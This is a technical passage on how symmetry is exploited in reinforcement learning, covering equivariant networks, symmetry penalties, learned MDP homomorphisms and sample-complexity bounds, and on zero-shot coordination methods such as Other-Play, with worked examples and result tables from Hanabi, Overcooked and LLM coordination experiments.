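Each layer of a neural network multiplies its input by a matrix of weights $W$ and then applies a simple non-linear function. van der Pol and colleagues derive the condition that makes a layer equivariant. Let $L_g$ be the matrix that applies a transformation $g$ to the layer's input, and $K_g$ the matrix that applies it to the output. The condition is

$$K_g W = W L_g \quad \text{for all } g \in G$$

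Transforming the input to an equivariant layer has the same effect as applying the corresponding transformation to its output. A stack of such layers is also equivariant.

For the cart and pole, the input $x$ consists of four numbers, and the reflection changes all their signs. Suppose a single layer turns them into a score for each push. The reflection swaps the two scores, so

$$L = -I, \qquad K = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W = \begin{pmatrix} w_{\text{left}} \\ w_{\text{right}} \end{pmatrix}$$

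Here $I$ is the identity matrix, and each row of $W$ holds four weights. $KW$ swaps the rows and $WL$ changes their signs, so the condition requires $w_{\text{left}} = -w_{\text{right}}$. Only four of the eight weights are free. The layer may also add a constant to each score, but the two constants have to be equal and cancel when the network compares the scores. This gives

$$\log \frac{\pi(\text{right} \mid x)}{\pi(\text{left} \mid x)} = 2\, w_{\text{right}} \cdot x$$

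If the pole leans 3 degrees to the right and the weights give a logit of 3 for pushing right, the policy pushes right with probability 95 per cent. In the mirrored state the logit is −3, and the policy pushes left with the same probability.

Deeper networks need hidden layers that the reflection can act on. In the cart-pole network, hidden units come in pairs, and the reflection swaps the two members of each pair. Between one pair and another, the condition becomes $KW = WK$, with the solution

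$$W = \begin{pmatrix} a & b \\ b & a \end{pmatrix}$$

This leaves two free weights instead of four. The non-linear function acts on each unit separately, so applying the swap before or after it gives the same result. The estimate of a state's value has to be invariant, so the network gives both members of a pair equal weight when computing it.

Solving these equations by hand is laborious for larger groups. The paper automates it with a formula that turns any matrix into an equivariant one:

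$$S(W) = \frac{1}{|G|} \sum_{g \in G} K_g^{-1} W L_g$$

For the cart, this replaces the rows $w_{\text{left}}$ and $w_{\text{right}}$ with $\tfrac12(w_{\text{left}} - w_{\text{right}})$ and its negative. The program applies the formula to many random matrices and extracts a basis, a small set of matrices whose linear combinations include every equivariant matrix. Training adjusts only the coefficients of these basis matrices, so the policy is equivariant throughout training, whatever the data.

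van der Pol and colleagues tested the method on cart-pole, on a pursuit game with fourfold rotational symmetry, and on the video game Pong, with 15 to 25 runs per task. The symmetric networks learned faster than ordinary ones in all three, although both had a similar number of trainable weights. On another video game, Breakout, the advantage was much smaller. In Pong and Breakout only the layers that process the image were equivariant, and ordinary layers then chose the action. The Pong agent thus learned faster without any guarantee that it would treat mirrored screens alike.

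Wang, Walters and Platt extended the approach to continuous rotations in their 2022 paper, *SO(2)-Equivariant Reinforcement Learning*. SO(2) is the group of all rotations in a plane. If the objects on a table turn by 30 degrees around a robot's gripper, the gripper's best movement turns by 30 degrees too. *Sample Complexity of Equivariant Reinforcement Learning* explains that optimal action values are invariant under these rotations.

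### Mirrored data and symmetry penalties

Designers can also leave the network unrestricted and encourage symmetry during training. One way is data augmentation, which adds a transformed copy of each experience to the training data. *Phase-Based Multi-Gait Learning for a Salamander-Like Robot* (2025) uses mirrored copies to bias the robot towards a symmetric policy.

A small model shows how this differs from building the symmetry in. Suppose the log-odds of pushing the cart right are $w \cdot x + b$, where $b$ is a preference for right in every state. Exact equivariance requires $b = 0$. Now train the policy to push right in state $x$ and left in its mirror image. With $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, the slope of the training error with respect to $b$ is

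$$\sigma(w \cdot x + b) - \sigma(w \cdot x - b)$$

This slope is positive when $b$ is positive, so training lowers $b$. At $b = 0.3$ the slope is 0.15 if $w \cdot x = 0$, but only 0.01 if $w \cdot x = 4$. So once the policy gives one action a high probability, mirrored data do little to remove the remaining bias.

A symmetry penalty measures the bias directly. *Learning a Vision-Based Footstep Planner for Hierarchical Walking Control* (2025) adds this term to the training error of a walking robot:

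$$w \sum_i \big\| \pi(s_i) - \Psi_{\text{act}}\big(\pi(\Psi_{\text{obs}}(s_i))\big) \big\|^2$$

$\Psi_{\text{obs}}$ mirrors what the robot observes and $\Psi_{\text{act}}$ mirrors its action. The term is zero if the policy responds to every mirrored observation with the mirrored action. The weight $w$, here 2, sets how much symmetry matters compared with reward.

Under the penalty, the learner can still act asymmetrically when the extra return exceeds the penalty. Suppose a gap of size $d$ between an action and its mirrored counterpart brings an extra return of $0.4d$ and incurs a penalty of $2d^2$. The net gain is largest at $d = 0.1$. This flexibility is useful if one of the robot's legs is weaker, but we can no longer infer the exact response in a mirrored state.

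van der Pol and colleagues compared their Pong network with two kinds of augmentation. One randomly flipped the training examples. The other ran the network on both the screen and its mirror image and averaged the two policies, after flipping one of them back. The averaged policy is exactly equivariant, yet the network with built-in symmetry still learned faster. The researchers' explanation is that augmentation doesn't make the network share its weights between mirrored situations as effectively.

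### Taking the first step

A deterministic equivariant policy can't choose between mirrored actions in a state that is its own mirror image, such as M in the row of five places. For example, a two-legged robot standing with its feet together has to send the same command to both legs, so it can jump or stand still, but it can't step forward with one foot.

Many learning methods avoid the problem during training because they add noise to the robot's movements. The noise soon puts one foot slightly ahead, and from then on the state is no longer symmetric. If the designer switches the noise off after training, a robot that starts in a perfectly symmetric position may get stuck.

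Canonicalisation, another way to exploit symmetry, avoids this. It converts each state to a standard version before passing it to the network, then converts the chosen action back. For the cart, the program could reflect every state in which the pole leans left, so that the network only receives states in which it leans right. When the pole is exactly vertical and the cart is at rest at the centre, the program can reflect the state or leave it alone, and whatever rule it follows also breaks the tie between the two pushes.

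### Learning the map during training

All these methods need a designer who knows the symmetry. *Continuous MDP Homomorphisms and Homomorphic Policy Gradient* (Rezaei-Shoshtari, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that learns an approximate homomorphism while it learns its task. One network represents the map $f$ from states to abstract states, and another represents the maps $g_s$ from actions to abstract actions.

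These networks are trained to minimise two errors. The first uses the lax distance described earlier. For pairs of past experiences, it penalises any mismatch between the distance separating the abstract states and the sum of the difference in rewards and the distance between the predicted next states. The second penalises mistakes in predicting the next abstract state from the current abstract state and action, and in predicting the reward from the current abstract state.

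The agent also learns two estimates of action values, one for the original MDP and one for the abstract MDP, and improves its policy with both. If the map is an exact homomorphism, both give the same direction of improvement. Let $\theta$ be the policy's parameters and let $J_g$ be the matrix of derivatives of $g_s(a)$ with respect to $a$. The abstract policy is $\bar\pi(f(s)) = g_s(\pi(s))$, and lifting preserves action values, so the chain rule gives

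$$\nabla_a Q \;\nabla_\theta \pi \;=\; \nabla_{\bar a} \bar Q \; J_g\, \nabla_\theta \pi \;=\; \nabla_{\bar a} \bar Q \;\nabla_\theta \bar\pi$$

One abstract state can stand for many original ones, so each experience improves the estimates for all of them. If the map is only approximate, the abstract estimate may be biased, and the earlier bounds on value errors apply.

*Policy Gradient Methods in the Presence of Symmetries and State Abstractions* (Panangaden, Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues, 2023) reports tests of the method on simulated control tasks, with ten runs for each. On 17 tasks in which the agent received the physical state directly, the method matched or beat three standard algorithms, DDPG, TD3 and SAC. On 14 tasks in which the agent saw only images, the comparison included DrQ-v2, then the leading method, and the gains were small overall. The results depended heavily on the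 task. The method did better where a symmetry was easy to learn, as with the cart-pole and the pendulum, and equally well or slightly worse on complex running tasks.

The learned maps picked up symmetries. For a pendulum, they gave the same abstract action to states and torques with opposite signs. For a four-legged robot, the map merged states involving corresponding legs. With only four numbers to represent each cart-pole image, as many as the true state has, the agent using these maps learned the task and the rival methods did not.

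The 2022 version requires the action map to be invertible, so it can rename actions but cannot merge them. Panangaden and colleagues removed this requirement by using stochastic policies. They tested the new version on a car that has to climb out of a valley and can also move sideways along it. The sideways movement doesn't affect the task, so an ideal map ignores it. The new version outperformed the old one on this task and on rotating a cylinder or an ellipsoid.

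A map learned this way depends on the rewards seen so far. If they have all been equal, a map that sends every state to the same point makes both training errors zero, just as an MDP with a constant reward reduces to one state. An agent that has not yet found a rare reward may therefore merge states that it will later need to tell apart.

### How much faster can learning be?

*Sample Complexity of Equivariant Reinforcement Learning* tries to quantify the gain. It counts the episodes in which an agent's policy falls more than $\varepsilon$ short of the best possible return. Each episode lasts $H$ steps, and $C$ is the largest number of states that can follow any one action. Apart from logarithmic factors, an earlier theorem by Dann and Brunskill limits the count, with probability at least $1-\delta$, to

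$$\frac{H^2\, C\, |\mathcal{S}|\,|\mathcal{A}|}{\varepsilon^2} \ln\frac{1}{\delta}$$

For an agent that learns in the reduced MDP, this bound can use the reduced numbers of states and actions. According to the paper, symmetry divides the bound by the product of the orbit sizes for states, actions and next states. The lower bound on the number of episodes any learner needs is divided by only the state and action orbit sizes. For continuous spaces, the analysis uses the number of small regions needed to cover the space instead of the number of individual states and actions.

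However, the factors for states and actions cannot always be multiplied. A symmetry transforms a state and an action together, so an orbit of state-action pairs has at most $|G|$ members. The reduced MDP therefore has at least this many pairs:

$$\frac{|\mathcal{S}|\,|\mathcal{A}|}{|G|}$$

A state of the cart and its mirror image, with two possible pushes in each, give four state-action pairs. Reflection groups these into two orbits, pushing towards the lean and pushing away from it. The paper's formula divides by 2 for states and by 2 again for actions, which leaves a single pair and would merge the right decision with the wrong one.

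The number of possible next states can also shrink by a factor of at most $|G|$. A mirror symmetry can therefore reduce the upper bound by a factor of up to 4, whereas multiplying three orbit sizes of 2 gives 8. Applying the known bound to the reduced MDP is still sound, provided we count the orbits of pairs directly.

The paper avoids the problem in its main example, a ring of $N$ cells, some of which contain mines. The agent moves one or two cells in either direction and looks for a goal. Rotating the ring does not change the actions, so the predicted gain is simply $N$, the number of rotations. In the experiments, the program canonicalised each ring by rotating the goal to a fixed position. The average number of steps needed was:

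| Cells in the ring | Ordinary learner | With canonicalisation | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 281 | 290 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 485 | 405 | 1.2 |
| 20 | 1,444 | 617 | 2.3 |
| 30 | 3,016 | 997 | 3.0 |
| 40 | 177,334 | 2,157 | 82 |

The measured gain is far below $N$ on rings of up to 30 cells and about twice $N$ at 40. The theorem compares guarantees for learners that treat every state separately, while these learners were neural networks, which can generalise between states even without canonicalisation. Symmetry helped more on larger rings, but the results in the table don't confirm the predicted factor. The paper also reports averages over ten random seeds but describes a setup with only one.

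The other experiments gave similar results. On a three-dimensional version of the ring, the ordinary learner ended with an average reward of −67 and the canonicalised one with 17. For Rubik's cubes, canonicalisation replaced each position with a standard choice among its 24 rotated versions. All methods solved every 2 × 2 cube. On 5 × 5 cubes, the success rate was 43 per cent for the ordinary learner, 84 per cent with canonicalisation and 81 per cent with an MDP homomorphic network. Sharing experience between rotated positions evidently mattered more than the method of sharing it. Canonicalisation also helped simulated robot arms learn to stack blocks and assemble nuts.

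### How a local obstacle spoils distant values

Real environments are rarely symmetric everywhere. *Partially Equivariant Reinforcement Learning in Symmetry-Breaking Environments* examines what happens when symmetry fails in a few places. Even a local mismatch can affect the values of distant states, because each value update passes errors back to preceding states.

The row of five places G1, A, M, B and G2 makes this concrete. Suppose a wall now blocks the step from B to G2, so an agent that tries it stays at B. A learner that insists on mirror symmetry cannot represent a wall on one side only. In the averaged, symmetric version of the environment, the outward steps from A and from B each succeed half the time. At $\gamma = 0.9$ the optimal values are:

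| Place | True value | Value in the symmetric version |
|---|---|---|
| A | 9.00 | 8.18 |
| M | 8.10 | 7.36 |
| B | 7.29 | 8.18 |

The wall doesn't affect any step from M, but M's value is wrong too. An equivariant policy also has to go from M to A and B with equal probability, although B is now a dead end.

The paper's remedy is to use symmetry only where it holds. A gate $\lambda(s,a)$ between 0 and 1 mixes the symmetric environment with the real one. At 0 the learner uses the symmetric rewards and transitions, and at 1 it uses the real ones. Let $Q_\lambda$ be the optimal action values in the mixture. Their error satisfies

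$$|Q_\lambda - Q^{\star}| \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma} \max_{s,a}\, \big(1 - \lambda(s,a)\big)\, e(s,a)$$

where $e(s,a)$ bounds the error that the symmetric version introduces in a single update. If the gate is 1 wherever the symmetry fails, the right-hand side is zero. With the gate at 0 everywhere, the bound is very loose. It allows an error of 90 in the row of five places, where the largest actual error in an action value is 1.6.

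The agent has to discover where the symmetry fails. It trains two networks to predict the next state, one equivariant and one unrestricted. Where their predictions differ by an unusual amount, the agent labels the symmetry as broken, and it trains a gate to recognise such cases. In those cases, the gate switches from an equivariant estimate of action values to an ordinary one. A second gate does the same for the policy if the symmetry seems broken for any action in the current state.

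The bound does not cover one failure of this design. In the row of five places, a perfect gate opens only for the outward steps from A and B. It stays closed at M because every step from M is symmetric, so the agent uses its equivariant estimate there, which must give left and right the same value. Their true optimal values are 8.1 and 6.56, which differ because they also depend on what happens after the first step. The agent can choose correctly at M only if the gate also opens in places where no single step breaks the symmetry.

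The gate may well open that widely in practice, since for grids with 30 or 40 obstacles, the best-performing version labelled at least 30 per cent of each batch of experience as broken.

### What happened in the tests

The first tests used a 15 × 15 grid with fourfold rotational symmetry. The agent observed its own position and the goal's, but not the obstacles. The obstacles broke the symmetry because they stayed in place when the agent and goal positions rotated. The symmetry would have held if the observations had included the obstacles and the rotation had moved them too.

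Without obstacles, the partially equivariant agent performed as well as a strictly equivariant one. As the number of obstacles increased, the strict agent's performance fell much faster than the others'. Methods that relax equivariance everywhere, so that the network can deviate slightly from symmetry in any state, did only a little better than an ordinary learner. The partially equivariant agent did best at every number of obstacles.

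The partially equivariant agent also did best when half of the obstacles became passable but carried a penalty, which broke the symmetry of the rewards instead of the transitions. In another version, moves went astray 35 per cent of the time, so agents sometimes got past an obstacle by chance. The strict agent recovered to a reasonable level, but the partially equivariant one still did best.

The results for simulated robots were more mixed. Contacts, joint limits and similar constraints break the symmetry in many of these tasks:

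| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Hopper, a one-legged robot | partial equivariance learned fastest, but an ordinary learner ended slightly higher |
| Ant, a four-legged robot | partial equivariance was clearly best |
| Swimmer, with nearly exact symmetry | strict and approximate equivariance ended highest |
| Fetch arm, reaching for a point | strict, approximate and partial equivariance did about equally well |
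| UR5e arm, reaching for a position and orientation | strict and approximate equivariance became unstable or collapsed, and partial equivariance was best |

Strict equivariance is thus a good choice if the symmetry is nearly exact and a risky one otherwise. The partial method is safer but takes longer to train because of its extra networks. If something breaks the symmetry almost everywhere, as gravity does for rotations that tip a robot over, the partial method has little advantage over an ordinary learner.

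### Do ordinary learners walk evenly?

Legged robots seem an ideal test of what training does with a symmetric body. Engineers often describe lopsided gaits as a known problem. The work on the salamander-like robot reports that ordinary reinforcement learning, without example motions to imitate, often produces asymmetric and sometimes unstable gaits. *Language-Guided Hierarchical Locomotion for Small-Scale Bipedal Robots* (2026) adds a symmetry penalty to address asymmetric gaits, which it attributes to training that exploits tiny numerical differences between the legs.

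These are engineers' reasons for using a symmetry method. They support the modest claim that a symmetric body and task do not guarantee a symmetric gait in a single run, but they don't show how often ordinary training produces a limp or how severe it is.

As with R1 and R2 earlier, counting left and right limps over many runs would help to find the cause. Chance alone should produce about as many of each, whereas a numerical difference in the simulated body could make most runs favour the same leg.

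An exactly equivariant policy can still produce an uneven gait. In an even gait, each step is the mirror image of the one before. But a robot could follow the rule "keep whichever foot is in front ahead of the other", which produces a permanent skip. This rule is equivariant because a robot that starts with its left foot forward moves as the mirror image of one that starts with its right foot forward, even though each robot's gait is uneven.

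Built-in equivariance lets us predict how a policy's behaviour in one situation relates to its behaviour in a symmetric one. If we see how such a robot recovers when its left foot slips, we know how the same policy responds when its right foot slips in the mirrored situation. This holds for every trained policy, including one that limps, but we first have to observe or calculate one of the two responses.

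## Can symmetry predict what an unfamiliar partner will do?

When two agents have to cooperate, the symmetries of their shared environment limit what each can predict about the other. If several choices are interchangeable, an agent cannot tell which one an unfamiliar partner will pick, so it may do better with a slightly worse choice that stands out. This works only if the partner reasons the same way. Some incompatible conventions are also equally good, and symmetry gives no reason to prefer any one of them.

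### Training apart, playing together

Zero-shot coordination is the problem of training agents separately so that they cooperate well the first time they meet. Their designers may agree on a training method beforehand, but not on conventions for a particular task. Self-driving cars from different manufacturers face a similar problem when they meet on a narrow road.

Researchers usually train a team by self-play, in which an agent practises with copies of itself. The copies can settle on any convention that works, and copies from another training run may settle on a different one. To detect this, researchers pair agents from separate runs in what they call cross-play, and compare the score with the self-play score.

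The standard model of such a task is a decentralised partially observable MDP (Dec-POMDP). Each agent sees only its own observations and chooses its own actions, and all agents receive the same reward. An automorphism of a Dec-POMDP is like an MDP automorphism, except that it also relabels the agents' observations and preserves their probabilities.

### The lever game

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers without communicating. If both pull the same lever, the reward is 0.9 for one particular lever and 1 for any of the other nine. If they pull different levers, they get nothing.

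The nine levers that pay 1 are interchangeable, since any permutation of them is an automorphism. A player who wants one of these can only pick at random and matches the partner one time in nine, for an average of about 0.11. The tenth lever has no counterpart, so both players can single it out and earn 0.9. Suppose each player pulls it with probability $q$ and otherwise picks at random among the nine. The expected reward is

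$$0.9\,q^2 + \frac{(1-q)^2}{9}$$

which is largest at $q = 1$. The odd lever would still be the better choice if it paid only 0.12.

A single agent can average an optimal policy over the automorphisms of its MDP without lowering its expected return, but two players who each do this independently can lose most of it. Suppose they score 1 when both pull the same one of nine interchangeable levers. "Always pull lever 3" scores 1 with a copy of itself, but if each player independently replaces 3 with a random one of the nine, the average score falls to 1/9.

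Self-play never leads to the tenth lever, because a team that trains together can always earn 1. A player who pulls the tenth lever therefore earns nothing with a partner trained by self-play, while a random choice among the other nine would earn about 0.11 on average. So the symmetry shows which levers a partner can single out, but to predict its choice we also need to know how it was trained.

### Averaging over relabelled partners

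Other-Play, the training method that Hu and colleagues propose, turns this reasoning into an objective. Let $J(\pi^1, \pi^2)$ be the expected return when the first player follows $\pi^1$ and the second follows $\pi^2$, and let $\Phi$ be the group of automorphisms. Other-Play looks for the pair of policies with the highest value of

$$J_{\mathrm{OP}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\phi \sim \Phi}\big[\, J(\pi^1, \phi\pi^2) \,\big]$$

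where $\phi$ is equally likely to be any member of the group. In the lever game, "always pull lever 3" has a value of 1/9 under this objective, and "always pull the tenth lever" has a value of 0.9.

Relabelling both players in the same way never changes their return. We can therefore apply a second random automorphism $\psi$ to both of them. Since $\psi\phi$ is then uniform and independent of $\psi$, we can write it as a new $\phi$:

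$$J_{\mathrm{OP}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\phi, \psi \sim \Phi}\big[\, J(\psi\pi^1, \phi\pi^2) \,\big]$$

This is the expected return of two players who each relabel their policy at random. Hu and colleagues argue that designers who share no labels can't avoid such relabelling, because a training method that can produce $\pi$ must be equally likely to produce $\phi\pi$. They conclude that when both designers use the same training method, no method can do better than Other-Play.

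The method needs only a small change to self-play. At the start of each practice game, the program gives each player its own random relabelling of the environment. A convention that depends on particular labels then fails during training and disappears.

### Early results in Hanabi

Hu and colleagues tested Other-Play on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. They give each other hints about colours or numbers and can score up to 25 points by playing the cards of each of the five colours in numerical order. Permuting the colours leaves the rules unchanged, which gives $5! = 120$ automorphisms.

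The researchers trained 12 agents with each of four methods. The base method was SAD, then the leading one for self-play. In two of the four, the agents also learned to predict whether their own cards were playable:

| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

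Other-Play greatly improved cross-play with almost no loss in self-play. Card prediction, which doesn't use symmetry, improved cross-play even more when used alone.

One ordinary SAD agent hinted a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", and its partner from another run took this to mean "play your second card". Other-Play removes conventions that depend on a particular colour. One agent trained with Other-Play used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". This convention is just as arbitrary, but permuting the colours doesn't change it, so Other-Play has no effect on it.

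In a small test, 20 members of a board game club each played one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a leading self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the first and 9.15 with the second.

These are early results. *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) reports that agents scored 24.45 in cross-play and 24.48 in self-play in two-player Hanabi, without being told about any symmetries. Agents trained this way still had the highest cross-play score in a November 2026 comparison in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026).

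### Symmetric policies from extra randomness

Forkel and colleagues used a standard learning algorithm with an unusually large entropy bonus, which rewards the agent for spreading probability over many actions. With a small bonus, the same algorithm scored 24.51 in self-play but only 15.45 in cross-play.

Forkel and colleagues prove that, if the bonus is large enough, training from any starting point leads to the same policy. That policy must be equivariant, because relabelling it by an automorphism gives a policy that training could also end at, and training has only one possible end point. The proof covers policies stored in a table and an idealised training process that follows the exact gradient in infinitely small steps. They withdrew an extension to ordinary noisy training after finding a mistake in its proof.

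A large bonus also makes agents act too randomly, so after training they always take their most probable action. This works well in Hanabi, but it can fail when a good plan relies on a partner who rarely makes mistakes.

A simple game shows this. Alice sees a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which it is. A correct guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can signal without losing points by switching a light on or leaving it off, but nothing in the game determines which signal means "cat". She can also give up some points to show Bob the animal, or end the game and take 1 point.

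Under Other-Play, either signalling convention earns an average of 0, because it earns 10 with a partner who shares it and −10 with one who uses the opposite. If the fee is 3, showing the animal earns 7 and is the best equivariant policy. Training with a large bonus finds this policy.

With a fee of 8, showing the animal is worth 2, which is still better than the 1 Alice gets for ending the game. But if Bob guesses wrong with probability $e$ even after seeing the animal, showing it is worth only $2 - 20e$, which is less than 1 if he errs more than 5 per cent of the time. A bonus large enough to remove the arbitrary signals makes Bob err more often than that, so Alice learns to end the game.

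### Repeat or switch?

In arguing for Other-Play, Hu and colleagues assume that its objective has only one optimal policy, up to relabelling. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) show in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* that this assumption can be false. In their example, two players choose between two levers in each of two rounds. They gain a point if they choose the same lever and lose a point if they don't, and each sees the other's first choice before the second round.

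The levers are interchangeable, so the players have to choose at random in the first round. If they happen to match, they can coordinate in the second round by both repeating their choice or by both switching to the other lever. If they don't match, they choose at random again. Either plan is worth

$$0 + \tfrac12 \times 1 + \tfrac12 \times 0 = \tfrac12$$

and both are optimal under Other-Play. But if one player repeats and the other switches, they always fail after a first success, and the value is −1/2.

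Swapping the levers leaves both "repeat" and "switch" unchanged, so both policies are equivariant and no automorphism maps one to the other. In Treutlein and colleagues' experiments, training runs learned the two policies equally often, so pairs of agents from separate runs score 0 on average, no better than if they always chose at random. The researchers suggest that the same problem may explain part of the gap of more than 8 points between self-play and cross-play for SAD with Other-Play in Hanabi.

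Treutlein and colleagues address this by adding a tie-breaking rule. Each designer trains up to 32 policies with Other-Play and keeps the one that ranks highest. To rank the policies, a program first replaces the labels in each game's history with numbers, given to actions and observations in the order they first appear. A neural network with fixed random weights, the same for all designers, then assigns a number to each history, and the program ranks the policies by their averages. Treutlein and colleagues prove that Other-Play with a suitable tie-breaking rule is optimal when designers share no labels. In two small games, the method came close to the best possible score.

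They nevertheless consider this unsatisfactory, because sharing a network with random weights is itself an arbitrary convention, and zero-shot coordination is meant to work without such conventions. A preference for simple policies, which might favour "repeat", would be easier to justify. They propose letting designers share only general ideas for a training method, not code, parameters or random seeds, but they admit that the line between an idea and an implementation detail is vague.

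Other-Play agents might fail to cooperate if different people had programmed them. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* using Yokai, another cooperative card game. They varied details such as the network type and the learning-rate schedule, and kept the 11 versions that did well in self-play. In cross-play, agents from the same version averaged 4.89 and agents from different versions averaged 4.85, so these details made no meaningful difference. However, one team produced all the versions from a single base algorithm, and independent designers might differ more.

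### Conventions that no relabelling connects

Other-Play prepares an agent only for partners whose policies are relabelled versions of its own. Muglich, Forkel and colleagues (2025), in *Expected Return Symmetries*, enlarge this set. An expected return symmetry is a relabelling of actions and observations that turns every optimal self-play policy into another optimal self-play policy:

$$\Phi^{\mathrm{ER}} = \{\, \phi : \phi\pi \in \Pi^{\star}_{\alpha} \text{ for every } \pi \in \Pi^{\star}_{\alpha} \,\}$$

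The set $\Pi^{\star}_{\alpha}$ contains the best policies among those that choose each action with probability proportional to $e^{Q/\alpha}$, where $Q$ is the action's value. These policies give every action some chance of being chosen. Without this requirement, a relabelling could be arbitrary in situations that optimal policies never reach.

Every automorphism of the game is an expected return symmetry, but there can be others. In one of Muglich and colleagues' examples, two players each choose action 0 or action 1. If both choose 0, they earn a point immediately. If both choose 1, they move to a different state and earn the point one step later, without discounting. If they choose differently, they earn nothing. Swapping the two actions is an expected return symmetry because it turns one optimal convention into the other, but it isn't an automorphism because it changes which state follows.

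This is similar to swapping L and R1 in the fork, which preserves the set of long-run outcomes but not the route to them. However, expected return symmetries preserve optimality for one given reward function, while the fork example used permutations to compare many reward functions.

Wang and Lawry (2026), in *On Symmetry for Characterizing Agent Heterogeneity in Multi-Agent Systems*, study the requirement that relabelling any policy must relabel its values in the same way. A relabelling that separately preserves the transitions, observations and rewards always meets this requirement, but some relabellings meet it without preserving all three. They also show that, in general, preserving the set of optimal policies neither implies this requirement nor follows from it.

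A larger class isn't always better for coordination. If the class contains only the do-nothing relabelling, Other-Play is the same as self-play. If it contained every possible change to a partner's policy, Other-Play would prepare the agent for a partner who acts at random. Muglich and colleagues therefore want a class that includes many different good policies and few bad ones.

A class of policies can discard useful information even when every policy in it is good. Suppose the example above had a third action that paid 0.6 if both players chose it. If separate self-play runs settle on action 0 and action 1 equally often, their agents average 0.5 in cross-play. Other-Play with the swap leads both players to the third action and earns 0.6. But the first two actions differ in the original dynamics, so agents whose designers agreed to prefer earlier rewards would both choose action 0 and earn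 1.

### Learning the transformations

Finding the automorphisms of a large game can be impractical, but an agent can learn approximate expected return symmetries through practice. In Hanabi, Muglich and colleagues used the following procedure:

1. Train six policies by self-play and freeze them.
2. Choose two actions at random and swap them.
3. Train a network to relabel the observations so that the frozen policies, with the swapped actions, score as highly as possible.
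4. Repeat the second and third steps for 64 swaps, and keep the 11 relabellings that preserve the score best.
5. Train a new policy with Other-Play, using these relabellings in place of the automorphisms.

The training in step 3 also encourages relabellings that undo themselves when applied twice and that still preserve the score when combined with other relabellings. Each designer runs the whole procedure independently.

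| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary self-play | 24.04 | 4.02 |
| Other-Play with all 120 colour permutations | 23.81 | 8.61 |
| Other-Play with 11 learned symmetries | 23.74 | 21.64 |

The learned symmetries closed most of the gap. Cross-play scores also depend heavily on the training settings, however, as Forkel and colleagues' 24.45 shows.

The results were weaker in Overcooked V2, a game in which players cook together in a small kitchen. Cross-play scores rose from 6.74 to 15.8, but self-play scores fell from 162 to 28. The gap between the two narrowed mainly because the agents became much worse at self-play.

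Expected return symmetries don't solve the two-lever problem either, because no relabelling of actions and observations turns "repeat" into "switch". The problem disappears with three levers. After a match, repeating is the only choice that stands out, since switching leaves two levers to choose from. After a mismatch, both players can choose the one lever neither has used.

The Hanabi results suggest that transformations that preserve the dynamics don't account for many of the partners an agent is likely to meet. Separate training runs can reach equally good conventions that differ by more than a change of labels. But expected return symmetries have to be learned from trained policies, whereas automorphisms follow from the rules of the game alone. Muglich and colleagues say their method depends heavily on which policies are used. A prediction from learned symmetries is therefore based partly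 on how earlier agents behaved.

*Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) points out that the environment's symmetries limit what Other-Play can achieve, and it lets agents use shared attention during the game as an additional signal.

### Labels as a way to coordinate

All these methods assume that the players share no labels, but real partners often share some. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, gave language models a lever game in which one lever stood out for its payoff of 1.01 and another for its label, "big red arrow". Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the higher payoff, while Claude Opus 4.5 chose the arrow in all six runs.

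Labels can help if both players interpret them the same way. In one signalling game, models that wrote their policies as programs matched the letters A and C to the numbers 1 and 2 in order, and coordinated almost perfectly. A method that ignores labels would have to choose a safe option with a lower reward.

In the game with the cat and the dog, however, models defaulted to different conventions. Gemini 3 Pro used the light to mean "cat", while GPT-5.2 took it to mean "dog". Alphabetical order doesn't determine which convention to use, because "cat" comes before "dog" in English but *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat) in German.

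Chirra and colleagues got much better results with newer models. Each model had two hours to write a program that plays a game, and could test the program only against itself. On six Overcooked V2 layouts, programs by Claude Fable 5.1 scored between 130 and 218 in cross-play, while published Other-Play agents scored between −11 and 62. In the nine-card version of Yokai with perfect memory, GPT-6 Astra's programs scored 7.3 and Other-Play agents scored 4.8. The models received no list of symmetries. Chirra and colleagues note that the models may have coordinated better because training on similar text gave them shared knowledge.

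### Partners trained in another way

High cross-play between runs of one method says little about other partners. Chirra and colleagues also paired two-player Hanabi agents with bots trained on records of human games, and with a bot that follows a set of conventions popular among human players:

| Agent | With another run of the same method | With bots trained on human games | With the convention bot |
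|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary self-play | 15.63 | 13.60 | 3.96 |
| self-play with a large entropy bonus | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
| program by Claude Fable 5.1 | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
| the same, with the conventions described in the prompt | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |
| self-play guided by a GPT-6 Astra program that knows the conventions | 24.14 | 21.75 | 21.97 |

The entropy bonus raised cross-play scores by almost nine points but did not clearly improve play with the other bots. Training had made the agents predictable to each other, but the human-like bots behaved differently.

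A description of the conventions raised Claude Fable 5.1's score with the convention bot from 14.87 to 20.25, close to the 21.05 the bot scores with a copy of itself. The rules of Hanabi, and therefore its symmetries, were the same with and without the description.
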